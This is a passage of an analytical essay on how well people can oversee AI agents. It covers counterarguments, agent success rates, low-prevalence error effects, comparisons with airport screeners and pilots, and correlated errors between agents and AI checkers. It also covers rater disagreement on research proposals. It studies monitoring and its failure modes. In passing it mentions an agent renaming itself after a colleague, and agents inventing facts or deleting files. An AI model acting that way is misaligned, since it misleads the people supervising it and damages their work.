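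Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their wider argument that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them:

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts and needs authorization along the way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that tired people may not read them.
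- Better alignment may make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences won't achieve it if the people giving feedback have stopped checking.

The reply about adaptation is only partly convincing. People can adapt well if they find out about their mistakes, but otherwise they may just learn to approve faster. Companies could also break the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence before training on them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. For example, they could give less weight to feedback from people who miss many planted errors.

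### How often are agents right?

Much of the research on skeptical operators assumes a system that is nearly always right. Whether an AI agent is that reliable depends on the task. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the results are at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the index and 89.3% on a test of operating a computer.

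How often a supervisor sees errors also depends on what they check. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, any bad step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99.1% of the time. The agent will complete about 40% of projects successfully. Someone who approves individual steps will see an error less than once in 100 requests on average, while someone who reviews finished projects will find that most are faulty.

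This is only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes. But it suggests that the low-prevalence effect is a greater danger for people who approve individual actions than for people who review finished work. A supervisor who reviews a whole project, however, may have to search hundreds of steps for the cause of a failure, and may find it only after the damage is done.

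### Screeners, pilots and agent supervisors

The best evidence on planted errors comes from airport screeners, and much of the evidence on skill comes from pilots, but supervising an AI agent differs from both jobs.

| | Airport screener | Airline pilot | Agent supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of fault | Mostly known kinds of item | Many known faults, some surprises | Open-ended |
| Finding the right answer | Search the bag | Compare other instruments | Run tests, or ask experts who may disagree |
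| Error rate | Real threats are always very rare | Fairly stable for a given aircraft | Can change with each model update |
| Volume and speed | One bag every few seconds | One flight, sometimes with seconds to react | Hundreds of requests, or days of unattended work |
| Shared errors | Bag searches are largely independent of the X-ray | One cause can disable several instruments | The agent and its checker may be similar models |

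An airport can build a training library of guns and knives because it knows roughly what screeners have to find. Nobody would have put an agent that renames itself after a colleague into a similar library for people who supervise AI agents. Trainers can still stage common faults, such as invented facts or deleted files, but staged failures and planted errors have narrow effects, which is a bigger drawback when new kinds of failure keep appearing.

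Model updates make a supervisor's past experience less reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, less than half the score of its successor. A supervisor who learned on the older model might reject too much of the new model's work, or keep looking for mistakes it no longer makes. Pan and colleagues report that newer models sometimes broke a company's existing workflows, so some teams kept older models running alongside them. Gaube and colleagues recommend that someone monitor results across many tasks, since a person checking individual outputs may not notice a gradual change.

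The volume of work is a disadvantage, but agent supervisors often have more time to decide than pilots do. They can pause an agent and undo many of its actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appear irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person might review the eight or so irreversible ones carefully instead of glancing at all 1,000. This works only if software can identify those eight. Even then, a series of reversible actions can cause harm if nobody notices in time.

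An agent and its AI checker may make the same mistakes, much as ice blocked several airspeed probes at once on Air France 447. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and AI models labeled the same entries in an astronomy pilot study. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.17 between the people and 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. Every pair of models agreed more than any human-model pair did. The models may have agreed because they were right or because they make the same mistakes.

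The greatest difference may be that some work can't be checked against known answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, a task that someone overseeing an AI researcher might face. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, estimated agreement was 53%, not far above chance. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that the researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. Agreement reached 77% when they kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, which left a final set of 92 pairs. The best AI model agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time.

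The 77% figure is uncertain. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more time might have helped.

If each pair has a right answer and two equally skilled researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. If a company used one researcher's verdicts as its answer key, a supervisor who never made a mistake would appear wrong on about 13% of the pairs. A company can't measure this kind of judgment well with planted errors, because it can't be sure which proposals are bad.
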